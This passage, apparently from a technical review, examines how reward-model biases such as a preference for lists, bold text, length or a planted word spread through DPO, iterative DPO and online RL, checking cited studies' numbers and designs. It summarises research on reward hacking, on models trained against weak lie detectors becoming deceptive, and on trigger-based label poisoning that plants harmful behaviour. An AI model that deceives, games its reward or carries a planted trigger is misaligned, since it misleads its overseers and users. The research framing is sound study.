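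They also prove that no measurement on a fixed set of answers can distinguish a successful correction from a substitution, even if it includes every answer's true quality. In their proof, the answers, the scores and the correction stay the same and only the reference model changes, yet the outcome ranges from success to harm. Measuring quality and the other suspect traits on the trained policy's own answers can distinguish the two, provided the developer has listed the right traits. None of the 30 published corrections they surveyed came with enough information to do this.

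## Iterative DPO: the same loss with repeated scoring

Iterative DPO keeps the DPO loss, which ignores the size of a score. Each round repeats the offline recipe on new answers from the current policy, so the reward model scores answers that earlier training has already changed, as in online RL. Developers usually use the latest policy both as the starting model for each round and as the reference model in the loss.

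### The reference model and the accumulation of bias

Suppose that the labels follow Bradley-Terry probabilities, and that each round reaches the exact optimum. The first round multiplies every answer's probability by $e^{r/\beta}$ and rescales. If the result becomes the next reference model, the second round multiplies by the same factor again. After $k$ rounds the policy is

$$\pi_k(y\mid x) \propto \pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\;e^{k\,r(x,y)/\beta}$$

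A single round at $\beta/k$ would give the same policy as $k$ rounds at $\beta$, so three rounds at 0.1 amount to one round at 0.033. Beta limits how far each round moves from the previous policy, but nothing pulls the policy back towards the original model. If the original model remains the reference, every round has the same optimum, and further rounds only improve how well the pairs cover the policy's answers.

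When a round starts from its own reference model, the implicit reward of every answer is zero. A pair in which the reward model scored a list above plain text therefore starts again at a loss of 0.69, with a large gradient, even if earlier rounds had already taught the policy to favour lists.

In the list example, the original model uses lists in 20% of its answers and beta is 1. The reward model gives each answer a random score with a spread of 1, plus 1 point if it contains a list. Lists then win 76% of mixed pairs, and each round multiplies the odds of a list by 3.17 relative to the reference model.

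| Reference model | List rate after round 1 | After round 2 | After round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 44% | 44% | 44% |
| Equal average of all earlier policies | 44% | 59% | 67% |
| Latest policy | 44% | 72% | 89% |
| Latest policy, with the spread halving each round | 44% | 90% | over 99.9% |

An unbiased reward model would leave the rate at 20% in every cell. In this idealized case, training reaches the minimum of the loss from any starting point, so it doesn't matter which model each round starts from. In practice, rounds stop before reaching the minimum, so a round that starts from the latest policy keeps most of what earlier rounds learned, while one that starts from the original model has to relearn it from the new pairs.

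*TPMM-DPO* (Fu and Xue, 2026) tests a more stable reference policy. Fu and Xue ran three rounds on a 3-billion-parameter Llama model, using a reward model to label the policy's own answers and then flipping 10% of the labels at random. With the latest policy as the reference, the win rate against the starting model peaked in round two and dropped in round three. The paper's alternative reference averages the parameters of all policies so far, using weights fitted to the preference labels. At its best setting, this method won 68.4% of comparisons, while a version whose weights tended to concentrate on a single policy won 63.0%.

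The second row of the table is a simplified version of this idea. The shift in the log-odds of a list grows as $1 + \tfrac12 + \tfrac13$ instead of $1+1+1$, so the bias still accumulates, but more slowly. Fitted weights may do worse than equal ones because they favour the policies that agree best with the labels, and if the labeller is biased, those may be the most biased policies. The experiment does not settle this. Random flips are noise, and in the list example they would weaken the bias by cutting the list's win rate from 76% to 71%. The study's gold reward came from the same reward model that labelled the pairs, so it cannot reveal that model's bias.

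### What changes when the answers are the policy's own

The last row of the table depends on the assumption that a policy's answers become more alike during training, so that a fixed bonus for lists or length determines which answer is preferred in more of the pairs.

Shen, Wang and colleagues (2024) found a result consistent with this in *AIPO*, using a single round of DPO on Mistral-7B-Instruct. They kept the prompts and reward model the same but replaced answers written by other models with the policy's own. The average answer on AlpacaEval 2.0 grew from 1,623 to 2,198 characters, and the length-controlled win rate rose from 20.8% to 23.7%. Some of the length growth in iterative DPO therefore comes from training on the policy's own answers, even before any round is repeated.

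The policy's own winners and losers were much more similar to each other than those in the existing dataset, and the policy gave both much higher probability. Shen and colleagues suspect that the reward model ranks such pairs less accurately and that the DPO loss responds too strongly to them. They did not measure which traits decided the close pairs, so a fixed bonus may plausibly contribute too.

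They also varied the number of rounds while holding the total number of pairs constant. Many small rounds reached a higher peak and trained more stably than a few large ones, but the gains became marginal as the rounds shrank further. They settled on 20,000 pairs per round. Repeated rounds also worsened the growth in length. Format bias appears to accumulate in the same way. Zhang and colleagues found about as much of it after one round on 20,000 pairs as after offline DPO on 60,000, and more in later rounds.

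### Answer length over three rounds

The best-known example of length growth comes from Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2024), in *Iterative Length-Regularized Direct Preference Optimization*. They trained OpenChat-3.5, a 7-billion-parameter model, for three rounds. The first round used the top two answers to each prompt in an existing dataset, Nectar. In each later round, the latest policy wrote two answers to each prompt, and the reward model Starling-RM-34B picked the winner. Training then started from that policy, which was also the reference model.

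Without a length penalty, the average answer on AlpacaEval 2.0 reached about 5,600 characters (roughly 900 words) by round three, against about 2,000 characters (roughly 330 words) for GPT-4. Shen and colleagues state that the benchmark reports length in characters.

In a second arm, Liu and colleagues added a length term to the loss from round two on, in the form Park and colleagues had used for offline DPO. The term's weight was 0.02 per token, so a winner 50 tokens longer than the loser started the round with a predicted win rate of 73% instead of 50%.

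| Model | Length-controlled win rate | Raw win rate | Characters per answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 17.7% | 12.4% | 1,376 |
| Round 1, no penalty | 29.4% | 30.5% | 2,058 |
| Round 2, with penalty | 42.1% | 41.7% | 1,938 |
| Round 3, with penalty | 50.5% | 50.3% | 2,045 |
| Round 3, no penalty | 45.5% | 57.6% | about 5,600 |

The paper's text gives the unpenalized policy a length-controlled win rate of 12%, but its results table lists 45.5%. The 12% is probably the gap between the raw and length-controlled rates, which is 12.1 points. The judge's preference for long answers thus inflated the unpenalized policy's win rate by about 12 points. With the penalty, the two rates are nearly equal.

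Results on other benchmarks suggest that much of the extra length was worthless. On Arena-Hard, a set of difficult user requests, the unpenalized policy won 18.1% of comparisons after three rounds, while a policy that had one round of DPO won 22.1%. The penalized policy won 20.7%, also less than the single-round policy. The penalized policy's accuracy on school mathematics problems fell from 73.7% after round one to 65.8% after round three, so holding length constant did not prevent other damage.

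These runs had no control with an unbiased reward model, so it is unclear how much of the growth came from Starling's scores and how much from DPO itself. DPO lengthened answers in the experiments by Park and colleagues even though the bias in the human labels was slight. A length penalty does not always make much difference. In *Debiasing Online Preference Learning via Preference Feature Preservation* (2025), subtracting one from the reward cut the average answer after iterative DPO from 1,709 to 1,689, and the loss from Park and colleagues cut it to 1,613. Those answers were much shorter to begin with, so there was less to remove.

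### More passes, more rounds and more candidates

Liu and colleagues found that training longer on the first round's pairs, instead of scoring new ones, gave no significant improvement after the first pass through the data. Chen, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Bootstrapping Language Models with DPO Implicit Rewards*, continued to train Zephyr-7B, which had already been through DPO, on a subset of its original pairs. Its length-controlled win rate rose from 12.7% to 13.4% after one round, then fell to 5.0% after a second. When they updated the reference model between the two rounds, the final rate was 4.6%. A Llama model of similar size improved slightly under the same treatment.

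New answers therefore matter, but so does the number of candidates per prompt. Sampling more gives the labeller more chances to make a mistake that training then copies. Rao, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Mining or Synthesis?*, studied this in iterative DPO on mathematics, where a program called a verifier checks answers in place of a reward model. If a policy solves a problem with probability $\alpha$ and the verifier passes a share $\varepsilon$ of wrong answers, the proportion of passing answers that are wrong is

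$$\frac{(1-\alpha)\,\varepsilon}{\alpha + (1-\alpha)\,\varepsilon}$$

With $\varepsilon$ at 5%, that proportion is 5% on a problem the policy solves half the time and 49% on one it solves 5% of the time. A pair from the harder problem enters the data only if a sampled answer passes, which seldom happens in a small sample but often happens in a large one.

Human experts checked this on real answers. Of the passing answers, 28% were wrong when the policy needed two attempts to produce both a passing and a failing answer, 35% when it needed three or four, and 49% when it needed five to eight. Learning from rare winners also requires larger changes to the policy. Raising an answer's probability from 1 in 4 to 1 in 2 takes a KL divergence of 0.14, and raising it from 1 in 16 to 1 in 2 takes 0.73. In tests on Llama-3.1-8B, sampling 16 candidates instead of 2 tripled the number of training pairs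 but slightly lowered the average score, from 21.7 to 20.7.

A reward model's abnormally high scores on rare answers should behave like the verifier's errors. Its consistent biases show up even in small samples, although picking the best and worst of many candidates strengthens them too, as in the list example with five samples.

### DPO's own implicit reward as the labeller

After a round of DPO, the policy and its reference model together define an implicit reward, and that reward can label the next round's pairs. Chen and colleagues built a loop on this idea that needs no separate reward model. In round $t$, the policy from the previous round writes 16 answers to each prompt, and each answer gets the score

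$$\beta\log\frac{\pi_{t-1}(y\mid x)}{\pi_{t-2}(y\mid x)}$$

The highest-scoring and lowest-scoring answers form the pair.

This score is high for whatever the last round made more likely. In the list example, suppose that round raised the odds of a list by a factor of 3.17. The implicit reward then gives every list answer a 1.15-point bonus in the next round, even if nobody has judged a list since. A bias that came from a reward model can therefore persist after the reward model is no longer used.

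Chen and colleagues saw the effect with length, though their first labels came from GPT-4. Winners and losers were almost equal in length in that original dataset, but in the first pairs labelled using the implicit reward, winners averaged 1,031 characters more than losers. Park and colleagues had earlier found, similarly, that an implicit reward correlated with length on the policy's own answers but hardly at all on the dataset's.

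To correct this, Chen and colleagues subtracted a penalty per character from the score before choosing the pairs. They searched for the penalty that brought the average length gap closest to zero, which avoided training many policies to tune it. A penalty of 0.023 per character reduced the gap from 1,031 to −21. After one round, Zephyr-7B's answers averaged 2,109 characters with the penalty and 2,570 without it, and the length-controlled win rate was 18.9% with the penalty and 13.3% without it. Doubling the penalty cut answers to 876 characters and lowered the win rate to 14.4%, so some of the length was useful. When the original pairs made up half of the data, answers averaged 1,848 characters and the win rate was highest, at 19.0%.

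The implicit reward agreed with GPT-4o on 69.8% of 500 pairs of the policy's own answers, compared with 62.4% for an ordinary reward model trained on the same comparisons. Lin and colleagues found that ordinary reward models did better on answers from other sources, so the implicit reward's advantage may be limited to answers like those the policy already writes. GPT-4o may also share the implicit reward's bias toward longer answers. The loop stopped producing gains after three rounds.

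### Repeated finetuning without an outside reward model

Roe, Sanderson and colleagues (2026), in *Iterative Finetuning is Mostly Idempotent*, compared the two starting points directly. They first trained Qwen3-4B-Instruct with DPO on 100 examples of a planted trait, such as superstitious optimism or a mystical, effusive tone. Each later cycle used the latest model's answers as winners and the original model's answers as losers, so the trait was never scored. The loop simulates users who always prefer the newest version of a product.

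When each cycle started from the latest model, the traits usually grew. GPT-4o-mini rated their strength on a scale of 1 to 100, using 12 questions per trait. The optimistic and mystical traits rose over the cycles, in some runs to an extreme level. Misanthropy rose moderately, and the tendency to give harmful financial advice hardly rose at all. The answers mostly stayed coherent by the judge's rating, but in one mystical run the average sentence became much shorter by the fourth cycle. Traits also grew when the rejected answers came from the model two cycles back instead of the original model.

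This growth mostly disappeared when each cycle restarted from the original model. The exception was the combination of a constant learning rate and a large set of pairs, where the scores stopped rising after the second cycle. Continuing from the latest model is not enough to cause amplification, since the same 4-billion-parameter model showed none when the researchers repeatedly trained it to imitate its own documents.

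The list example gives a reason for the contrast. Suppose the original model uses lists 20% of the time, the planted trait has raised this to 25%, and beta is 1. Pairs made from the two models' answers favour lists by the ratio between the two models' odds. If the original model is the reference, DPO reproduces that ratio, and the rate stays at 25%. If the latest model is the reference, DPO applies the ratio on top of the existing shift, which doubles the shift in log-odds every cycle. Over four cycles, the rate goes from 25% to 31%, 44%, 71% and 96%. The slow start matches the experiment, where models from the early cycles scored close to the original model.

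This calculation cannot predict the size of the effect. Roe and colleagues used betas between 0.025 and 0.4, and at those values an exact fit would increase the shift even after a restart. Their runs used 40 to 160 pairs per cycle and saw each pair once, so training stopped far short of an exact fit. They also changed the reference model and the starting point together, so their experiment does not separate the effects of the two.

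An outside reward model, by contrast, applies the same standard in every round unless developers retrain it. It can counteract a trait that it scores low, even if the latest policy shows that trait strongly. But if it over-scores the trait, restarting from the original model only prevents the bias from building up across rounds, and the bias from one full round remains. With the original model as both starting point and reference, the list rate in the earlier table still rises from 20% to 44%.

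### Conservative DPO before online RL

Developers sometimes run offline DPO first and online RL afterwards. *Pessimism's Paradox* (Sahoo, Chadha and colleagues, 2026), a workshop paper, claims that using a large beta in the first phase makes reward hacking worse, even though the policy then enters the second phase close to the reference model and to the answers that the reward model has learned to score.

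They trained Qwen3-14B by DPO on chat comparisons with betas of 0.310, 1.000 and 2.379. They then trained each policy online on mathematics problems, using the DPO policy as the reference and the average score of three small reward models as the reward. Accuracy on those problems served as the gold measure. At each step they divided the average score and the accuracy by their values at the start of the online phase, then subtracted the accuracy ratio from the score ratio. Their measure of damage sums this gap over the steps where it is positive. It rose with beta, from 31.1 to 43.0 to 145.8.

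The claim rests on three runs with different betas, and three numbers would fall in the predicted order by chance one time in six. The researchers estimated a safe limit of about 1.08 for beta by fitting a curve to the three points, but the curve has three free parameters, so it would pass through the points whatever they were.

The measure itself is also doubtful. The gap was mostly negative, meaning accuracy had risen more than the learned score relative to their starting values, which is the opposite of reward hacking. The paper nevertheless interprets the negative values as the learned score overestimating performance. In the run with the smallest beta, the gap fell to about −3 million. A first measured accuracy of zero would explain this, because the formula would then divide later accuracies by a rounding constant of about 0.00000012, turning an accuracy of 36% into 3 million. The damage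 measure discards all these negative values and keeps only the positive steps.

The proposed explanation is that a large beta narrows the policy's range of answers, which makes it easier to push towards the reward models' errors. But the three DPO policies had nearly identical entropy, the usual measure of that range, at 0.81 to 0.82. The appendix is meant to prove that entropy falls as beta rises, but the derivative in its last line is positive, which means entropy rises. The derivation also leaves out the reference model's probabilities, so it is correct only if the reference model gives all answers equal probability. The most conservative policy's answers were closer to the reward models' training data, although the three reward models disagreed more about them.

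Beta also set the strength of the KL penalty in the online phase, so the three runs differed in both phases. Their results cannot be attributed to the offline phase alone.

An idealized calculation suggests how a conservative start could look worse without being worse. If the same biased score drives both phases and the online beta stays at 1, the phases act like two rounds of iterative DPO with an updated reference. The total shift in the log-odds of a list is then $1/\beta_1 + 1$, where $\beta_1$ is the DPO beta.

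| Beta in the DPO phase | List rate after DPO | List rate after online RL | Increase during online RL |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.310 | 86% | 94% | 8 points |
| 2.379 | 28% | 51% | 23 points |

The conservative policy picks up more bias during the online phase because it has more room to change, but it ends with far less bias overall. Measuring bias only from the start of online RL would therefore rank the two policies in the wrong order. A fair test would vary only the offline beta, hold the online penalty fixed, and measure how much each trait changes from the original model.

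## Experiments that send one biased scorer down both routes

A clean comparison of the two routes would use the same language model and the same reward model, with a known bias, and change only the training method. Zhang and colleagues came closest. Several other studies comparing DPO with online RL used preferences from different sources for the two methods.

### Planting a preference for bold text and lists

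Zhang and colleagues deliberately biased a reward model by adding the small sets of pairs described earlier, in which the formatted version of an answer always beat the plain one. The size of the set mattered little. The reward model preferred lists in 71.5% of test pairs when list pairs made up 0.14% of its training data (at most about 100 pairs), in 77.5% at 0.7%, and in 79.5% at 1.4%.

The reward model for the main comparison was biased toward both bold text and lists. Bold pairs made up 0.7% of its training data and list pairs 1.4%, because the preference for bold text tended to dominate when the shares were equal. The model chose the bold version in 83% of test pairs and the list version in 80%. These figures measure how often the formatted version won but not by how much, so the two biases may differ in strength.

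The researchers first tested offline DPO alone. They took Llama-3-8B-it, a model that already formats heavily, and had four reward models score five of its answers to each of about 59,000 prompts. One reward model was unaltered, and the other three had planted biases towards lists, bold text or both. All four trained policies used more bold text and more lists than the starting model. The policy from the bold-biased reward model shifted further towards bold text, and the one from the doubly biased reward model used more of both formats than the policy from the unaltered reward model.

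The unaltered reward model, which serves as the control for measuring bias transfer, accounts for part of the rise. This may be because it had a leftover bias, since it still chose the bold version in 57.5% of test pairs, or because the formats suited some of the prompts. Best-of-$n$ sampling gave similar results. All four reward models picked more formatted answers as $n$ grew. With the doubly biased one, the share of answers with bold text rose from 42.8% to 51.9% and the share with lists from 57.1% to 64.4%.

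### One reward model, three ways of training

To compare the routes, Zhang and colleagues switched to Llama-3-8B-SFT, which uses much less formatting. They used the doubly biased reward model for every method. Offline DPO received all 60,000 prompts at once and iterative DPO in three rounds, with five sampled answers to each prompt.

| Model | Answers with bold text | Answers with lists | Length-controlled win rate | School mathematics |
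|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 0.4% | 27.0% | 10.2% | 76.9% |
| Offline DPO | 4.2% | 44.8% | 21.4% | 79.4% |
| Iterative DPO, round 3 | 26.9% | 55.6% | 33.1% | 80.5% |
| PPO | 22.7% | 46.9% | 28.8% | 73.6% |

Iterative DPO used bold text and lists more often than offline DPO. PPO used bold text far more often than offline DPO, but its list rate was only 2.1 points higher. The paper does not specify which prompts these rates come from. If they come from the 805 prompts of AlpacaEval, with one answer each, two equally biased models would typically differ by about 2.5 points by chance. The data therefore support a higher list rate for iterative DPO but not for PPO.

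Bold text was rare in the starting model's answers, which probably explains much of the gap between the two formats. If 0.37% of its answers contain bold text, five samples will include at least one such answer for only 1.8% of prompts. Offline DPO would then have had at most about 1,100 pairs, out of 60,000, from which to learn the reward model's bias toward bold text. Lists were already common, at 27% of answers, so five samples would include both a list answer and a plain one for up to 79% of prompts. The real figure must be lower because some prompts call for lists much more than others.

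Iterative DPO can overcome this shortage. After one round, its policy was about as biased as the one from offline DPO. A policy that uses bold text in 4.2% of its answers would use it in at least one of five samples for 19% of prompts. The second round would then have about 3,900 prompts to learn the preference from, up from about 370 in the first. The same happens in PPO, because each update that makes bold text more common also gives the reward model more of it to score.

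The first-round result also shows that the amount of training data was not the main limit on offline DPO. Offline DPO and the first iterative round started from the same model, but offline DPO used three times as many pairs. With two passes through the pairs and batches of 128, it made about 940 updates, compared with about 310 in the first round. The extra pairs and updates added little bias.

### Bias for each point of quality

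The ranking changes when the added formatting is measured relative to each method's gain in win rate. Per point of length-controlled win rate gained, offline DPO added the most lists (1.6 points, compared with 1.3 for iterative DPO and 1.1 for PPO) but the least bold text (0.3 points, compared with about 1.2 for each of the others).

These ratios are rough because the judge used to measure the win rate shares the bias under study, so some of the extra wins for iterative DPO and PPO may be due to their bold text. The mathematics scores do not depend on a judge. Iterative DPO gained 3.6 points on school mathematics problems while PPO lost 3.3, so more formatting did not always come with worse content. Scores on harder mathematics and on programming changed by less than 2 points for every method.

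The choice of reward model can matter as much as the route. Zhang and colleagues list two public models that other teams trained from the same starting model, using reward models fitted to more data without planted pairs. The model trained with iterative DPO used bold text in 41.5% of its answers and lists in 48.7%, while the one trained with PPO used bold text in 7.9% and lists in 57.4%. An ordinary reward model led to more bold text than the planted bias did, so the rates in the table above are not extreme.

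### Differences other than the route

The three methods differed in more than when the reward model scored the answers. Iterative DPO also replaced its reference model after every round, which can by itself make bias accumulate. Offline DPO multiplied the starting model's odds of a list by 2.2 and its odds of bold text by about 12. If each of three rounds had done the same, the policy would have used lists in 80% of its answers and bold text in 86%. The observed rates were far lower, so the moving reference model could account for all the extra bias, even if fresh answers added none. A run of iterative DPO that kept the original reference model would have separated the two effects.

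PPO also started with a KL coefficient one-tenth of DPO's. If both methods had reached their optimum with the same bonus for lists, PPO's shift in log-odds would have been ten times larger. The shifts for lists were nearly equal, at 0.87 for PPO and 0.79 for offline DPO. PPO therefore probably stopped far from its optimum, and its final list rate depended on how long it trained and how large its steps were. A longer PPO run might have ended with a list rate well above iterative DPO's. Since the researchers did not match the KL divergence of the trained policies, the results also do not show which method adds more bias per unit of KL divergence.

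The control from the first experiment is missing here too, since the table has no run of iterative DPO or PPO with the unaltered reward model. The gap between methods could come partly from stronger training increasing formatting in general. This is a real possibility because all four reward models increased formatting under offline DPO. The table therefore shows the total change in formatting for each method, and how much of it is due to bias transfer is unknown.

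Offline DPO trained on pairs of the starting model's own answers, an advantage that many developers would not give it. Answers written by other models might contain much more bold text than the starting model produces, and the policy could then learn the bias from the labels sooner. The ranking in the table may not hold for datasets of such answers.

Formatting is also one of the easiest things for a policy to change, so the results may not extend to biases that require changes in content. *Preference Learning with Lie Detectors can Induce Honesty or Evasion* (2025) examines deception instead, and reports that when the lie detector was weak, models trained with GRPO ended up deceptive far more often than those trained with DPO.

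Zhang and colleagues also tried to remove format bias from the reward model. They gave the model one output for quality and another for format, and added a loss term to reduce how closely the quality output tracks the number of bold words or list items. On unfiltered data, this reduced the preference for lists from 92.5% to about 54% and the preference for bold text from 89% to about 53%, with little loss of accuracy on other comparisons. They did not train a policy with the corrected reward model, so its effect on either route is unknown. Lamparth and colleagues showed that a correction that works on fixed answers can still fail in training.

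### A bias that comes from the policy's own answers

A trait can also spread when the judge does not favour it. In *Alignment Tampering*, Hahm, Hadfield-Menell and Lee (2026) fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B so that its good answers tended to mention "AI" and its poor ones did not, mainly on prompts that contained a common phrase. GPT-4.1 then ranked four of this model's answers to each of 5,120 prompts by helpfulness and harmlessness, and the best and worst became a pair. But when two answers had similar content, GPT-4.1 preferred the one without "AI" in 79.4% of cases.

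The pairs still favoured the word "AI" because it tended to appear in better answers. In 41.2% of pairs only the winner mentioned it, and in 0.12% only the loser did. Human annotators who repeated part of the ranking produced a similar imbalance (36.1% and 1.3%). Hahm and colleagues then ran DPO directly on the GPT-4.1 pairs, and fitted a reward model to the same pairs for PPO and best-of-$n$.

| Method | Answers that mention "AI" before | After |
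|---|---|---|
| PPO | 19.4% | 100% |
| DPO | 19.4% | 100% |
| Best-of-16 | 20% | 60% |

PPO and DPO reached the same rate, but both hit the ceiling, which hides any difference in how strongly they transfer bias. The word won 99.7% of the mixed pairs, as lists did in the earlier example when the candidates were nearly alike. For a policy that could change only how often it uses the word, an exact DPO fit at the beta of 0.1 would raise the log-odds of using it by 58, while a rise of 6 is enough to go from 19.4% to 99%. PPO had a beta of 0.001, so even a small bonus for the word would have pushed its optimum to the ceiling. Comparing the methods before saturation, at equal KL divergence, would be more informative.

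The two routes also used different scorers, since DPO learned from GPT-4.1's rankings and PPO learned from a reward model trained to imitate them. To test each for a preference for the word "AI", Hahm and colleagues generated pairs of similar answers, one with the word and one without, for 1,000 new prompts. The reward model scored the answer with the word higher in 76.9% of pairs, and DPO's implicit reward did so in 74.4%, a gap small enough to be chance. The two methods thus picked up a similar preference from the same comparisons, but this does not show what DPO would have done with labels from the reward model.

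This paired test also predicts the trained policy's behavior poorly. Hahm and colleagues repeated PPO with three existing reward models designed to resist exploitation. InfoRM compresses the reward model's internal representation to discard information that does not help predict the label. WARM averages the parameters of several reward models, and RRM adds training pairs in which the losing answer belongs to a different prompt.

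| Reward model | Favours the answer with "AI" in similar pairs | Highest rate of "AI" under PPO |
|---|---|---|
| RRM | 62.6% | 67% |
| Ordinary | 76.9% | 100% |
| InfoRM | 87.0% | 59% |
| WARM | 96.8% | 100% |

InfoRM had a stronger preference for the word than the ordinary reward model but led to a much lower rate. One reason may be that the policy also learned less about quality from InfoRM. Policies trained with InfoRM and RRM won at most 64% and 70% of comparisons with the starting model, respectively, while WARM's passed 90%. Ranking these four reward models by the paired test alone would have put them in the wrong order.

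### Separating the scorer's bias from the policy's

Bias transfer, as defined here, requires a reward model that over-scores the trait, and much of the rise to 100% may have had another cause. Hahm and colleagues ran best-of-$n$ with four outside reward models, all of which usually preferred the answer without "AI" when the content was similar. The rate of the word still rose with $n$, because the tampered policy's answers that contained the word tended to be better. When the researchers removed this correlation between the word and quality, the rate did not rise. With a weak correlation, it rose from 11% to 33% at $n = 16$.

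The closest test of transfer alone used starting models without the built-in link. The researchers fine-tuned Qwen3-4B and Llama-3.2-3B on ordinary conversations and fitted reward models to the biased pairs from the tampered policy. PPO with these reward models raised the rate of the word "AI" from 10.0% to 21.4% for Qwen and from 11.0% to 15.0% for Llama, measured at the point in training with the highest win rate. The rise probably came from the biased scorer, because selection by an outside reward model that did not favour the word slightly lowered its rate for both models. Both increases are far smaller than the 80 points in the main experiment. The researchers did not train the clean models with DPO, so this test cannot compare the two routes.

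In another experiment, the researchers repeated the cycle five times, retraining the reward model each time. In each round, GPT-4.1 ranked new answers from the best policy so far, the researchers added the resulting pairs to the old ones, and PPO started again from the initial model. The rate of "AI" rose quickly in the first three rounds, more slowly in the fourth and much less in the fifth. Iterative DPO with a fixed reward model lacks the correction that retraining provides.

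The correction worked because the policies from earlier rounds mentioned "AI" almost every time. By the fifth round, both answers mentioned it in 64.5% of pairs, up from 3.1%, and a reward model can learn about quality from such pairs but not about the word. The share of pairs in which only the winner had the word fell from 41.2% to 16.9%. The data still contained the bias, however, because when only one answer had the word, that answer won over 99% of the time. The fifth round probably reduced the spread of the word by giving those pairs less weight in a limited amount of training. It also slowed the gain in quality, because quality and use of the word rose together in this policy.

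### Social bias and two sources of preferences

*BiasGRPO* (Reddy, Yang and Zhai, 2026) also compares how well DPO, PPO and GRPO reduce bias, meaning prejudice against social groups, but the three methods did not share a scorer. PPO and GRPO used a small reward model that gives higher scores to less prejudiced text. The DPO arm used the IPO loss on pairs of favourable and unfavourable answers, most of them written by language models.

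GRPO reduced toxicity in Phi-2, a 2.7-billion-parameter model, more than offline DPO or PPO did. On BOLD, a set of prompts that tests how models write about social groups, average toxicity fell from 0.029 to 0.014 with GRPO, 0.022 with offline DPO and 0.027 with PPO. GRPO and offline DPO had different sources of preferences, so this ranking is of little use for predicting how a reward model's errors would pass through each method.

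In an appendix experiment that comes closer to using a single scorer, Reddy and colleagues trained the same model with online DPO, apparently with the same reward model, and toxicity on BOLD hardly changed, at 0.029. GRPO with two answers per prompt reached 0.024. The two methods receive similar information, because when GRPO has only two answers, dividing by the group's spread leaves only which one scored higher.

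Toxicity fell to 0.014 with four answers per prompt and 0.012 with eight. Reddy and colleagues attribute the drop to comparing answers within a larger group, but a larger group also means more scored answers. Three passes over about 21,000 prompts give 126,000 scores with two answers per prompt and 504,000 with eight. Because the total number of scores was not held fixed, the experiment cannot separate the two explanations. Under either explanation, group size affects how far GRPO follows a scorer in a given number of passes, so two GRPO runs with the same biased reward model but different group sizes could transfer different amounts of its bias.

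The examples that Reddy and colleagues print suggest what GRPO may have learned from a weakness in the reward model, which was trained on ratings of single sentences and so had no training in whether an answer fits its prompt. It gave a bland sentence about a chess player's strategy 0.96 out of 1. When a prompt claimed that there was a jihadist in the White House, the GRPO policy replied with a remark about a friend who had served in the US Army. Reddy and colleagues interpret this as a refusal to engage with a harmful premise, and they cite the policy's stable TruthfulQA score as evidence that it still understands prompts. But they used the multiple-choice form, which does not test whether the policy's own answers stay on topic. The policy would also write such a reply if it had learned that harmless text scores well whether or not it is relevant, and a few examples cannot show which explanation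 is right.

### Poisoned labels answer a different question

Studies of label poisoning, in which an attacker corrupts part of the preference data so that the trained model misbehaves, also report how much altered data it takes to change a policy. *Is Poisoning a Real Threat to LLM Alignment?* (Pathmanathan, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2025) found that altering as little as 0.5% of the data could make a DPO policy behave harmfully whenever a specific trigger marker appeared in the prompt. Earlier work had found that PPO-based training needed at least 4%. Without a trigger, DPO needed about 25%.

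The DPO and PPO figures measure how much bad data each training process can tolerate, whereas a test of bias transfer fixes the scorer and measures how far the policy moves. The eightfold difference between the figures therefore does not show that DPO is eight times as sensitive to a biased scorer. The PPO figure also covers two steps, since the altered labels must first change the reward model, which must then change the policy. Here the reward model is already biased, so only the second step remains. The figures also come from different studies with different attack conditions, so the gap may not come from the training method.

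The difference between 0.5% and 25% comes from whether honest pairs conflict with the altered ones. If a trigger appears only in altered pairs, no honest pair conflicts with them. Without a trigger, the altered labels conflict with honest labels on similar prompts. The same explanation applies to the planted format bias. Zhang and colleagues had removed the formatted answers from the reward model's other training data, so almost nothing in that data conflicted with the 0.7% of pairs that were planted.

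Suppose honest labels treat lists and plain text equally, the reference model uses lists in 20% of its answers, and beta is 1, as in the earlier list example. If an attacker replaces 0.7% of the mixed pairs with pairs that a list wins, lists win 50.35% of them, and an exact DPO fit raises the list rate to only 20.2%. If a reward model instead learns to favour lists from those few pairs, it applies that preference to every pair it labels. If lists then won 77.5% of the mixed pairs, as they did the test pairs, the list rate would rise to 46%.

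A theoretical result in *Policy Teaching via Data Poisoning in Learning from Human Preferences* (Nika, Nöther and colleagues, 2025) seems to point the other way. The paper calculates how many altered comparisons an attacker needs to force a policy close to a chosen target. The further the target is from the reference model, the more DPO tends to stay near the reference model compared with RL on a learned reward. This is compatible with the 0.5% figure, because a policy can respond to a trigger while its other answers hardly change. The calculation also assumes that an attacker designs the data around a target policy and that the reward model has not yet learned from that data. A biased reward model has no target policy, and how much bias it passes on depends on how strongly training follows its scores.

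## Comparing the routes at equal distance from the starting model

Online training can produce a better model than offline DPO even when it adds more lists, bold text and length. The reward model's score mixes quality with bias, so a policy optimized further for that score usually gains more of both. Comparing policies at equal KL divergence from the starting model separates the effect of the route from the effect of the amount of training.

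### Win rate against KL divergence

*Understanding the performance gap between online and offline alignment algorithms* (Tang, Guo and colleagues, 2024) plots quality against KL divergence for both routes. Like Gao, Schulman and Hilton in their work on over-optimization, the Google DeepMind team used a large model in place of human judgement. They trained an 11-billion-parameter gold model on existing comparisons from four datasets (summaries, helpfulness dialogues, harmlessness dialogues and Chatbot Arena chats), then used it to relabel every comparison and treated its choices as the truth.

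The policies had 770 million parameters and all started from the same fine-tuned model. Both routes used the IPO loss. Offline training used the relabelled answers in the dataset. Online training sampled two new answers from the current policy for each prompt, and a proxy preference model of the same size, trained on the gold model's labels, picked the winner. The gold model measured quality by comparing each policy's answers to 2,048 prompts with those of a strong fixed policy.

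On all four datasets, win rates rose and then fell as the policies moved away from the starting model. At the same KL divergence, the online policies generally had higher win rates, and their peak win rate was also higher. The gap was larger for summaries and helpfulness than for chat and harmlessness. The offline route had more chances to do well, because Tang and colleagues pooled its results over several learning rates, betas and training lengths but ran online training with one fixed set of hyperparameters.

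The two routes used the same loss, starting model and judge, but learned from different labels. Offline training used the gold model's own choices, while online training used the proxy's imperfect approximation of them. The online route did better on quality despite its worse labels, which makes that result more impressive. But the comparison gives little evidence about bias transfer, because the offline policies never received the proxy's errors.

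The same model labeled the pairs and later judged the answers, so a mistaken scorer cannot explain why the offline curves fall. The cause must be in the loss and in how the policy generalized from the pairs, as in the earlier experiments on offline over-optimization.

This design cannot detect the gold model's own biases. If the gold model scores long answers higher because its annotators preferred them, longer answers count as better on both routes, and the curves show only the errors that the proxy adds.

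### Replaying the online data offline

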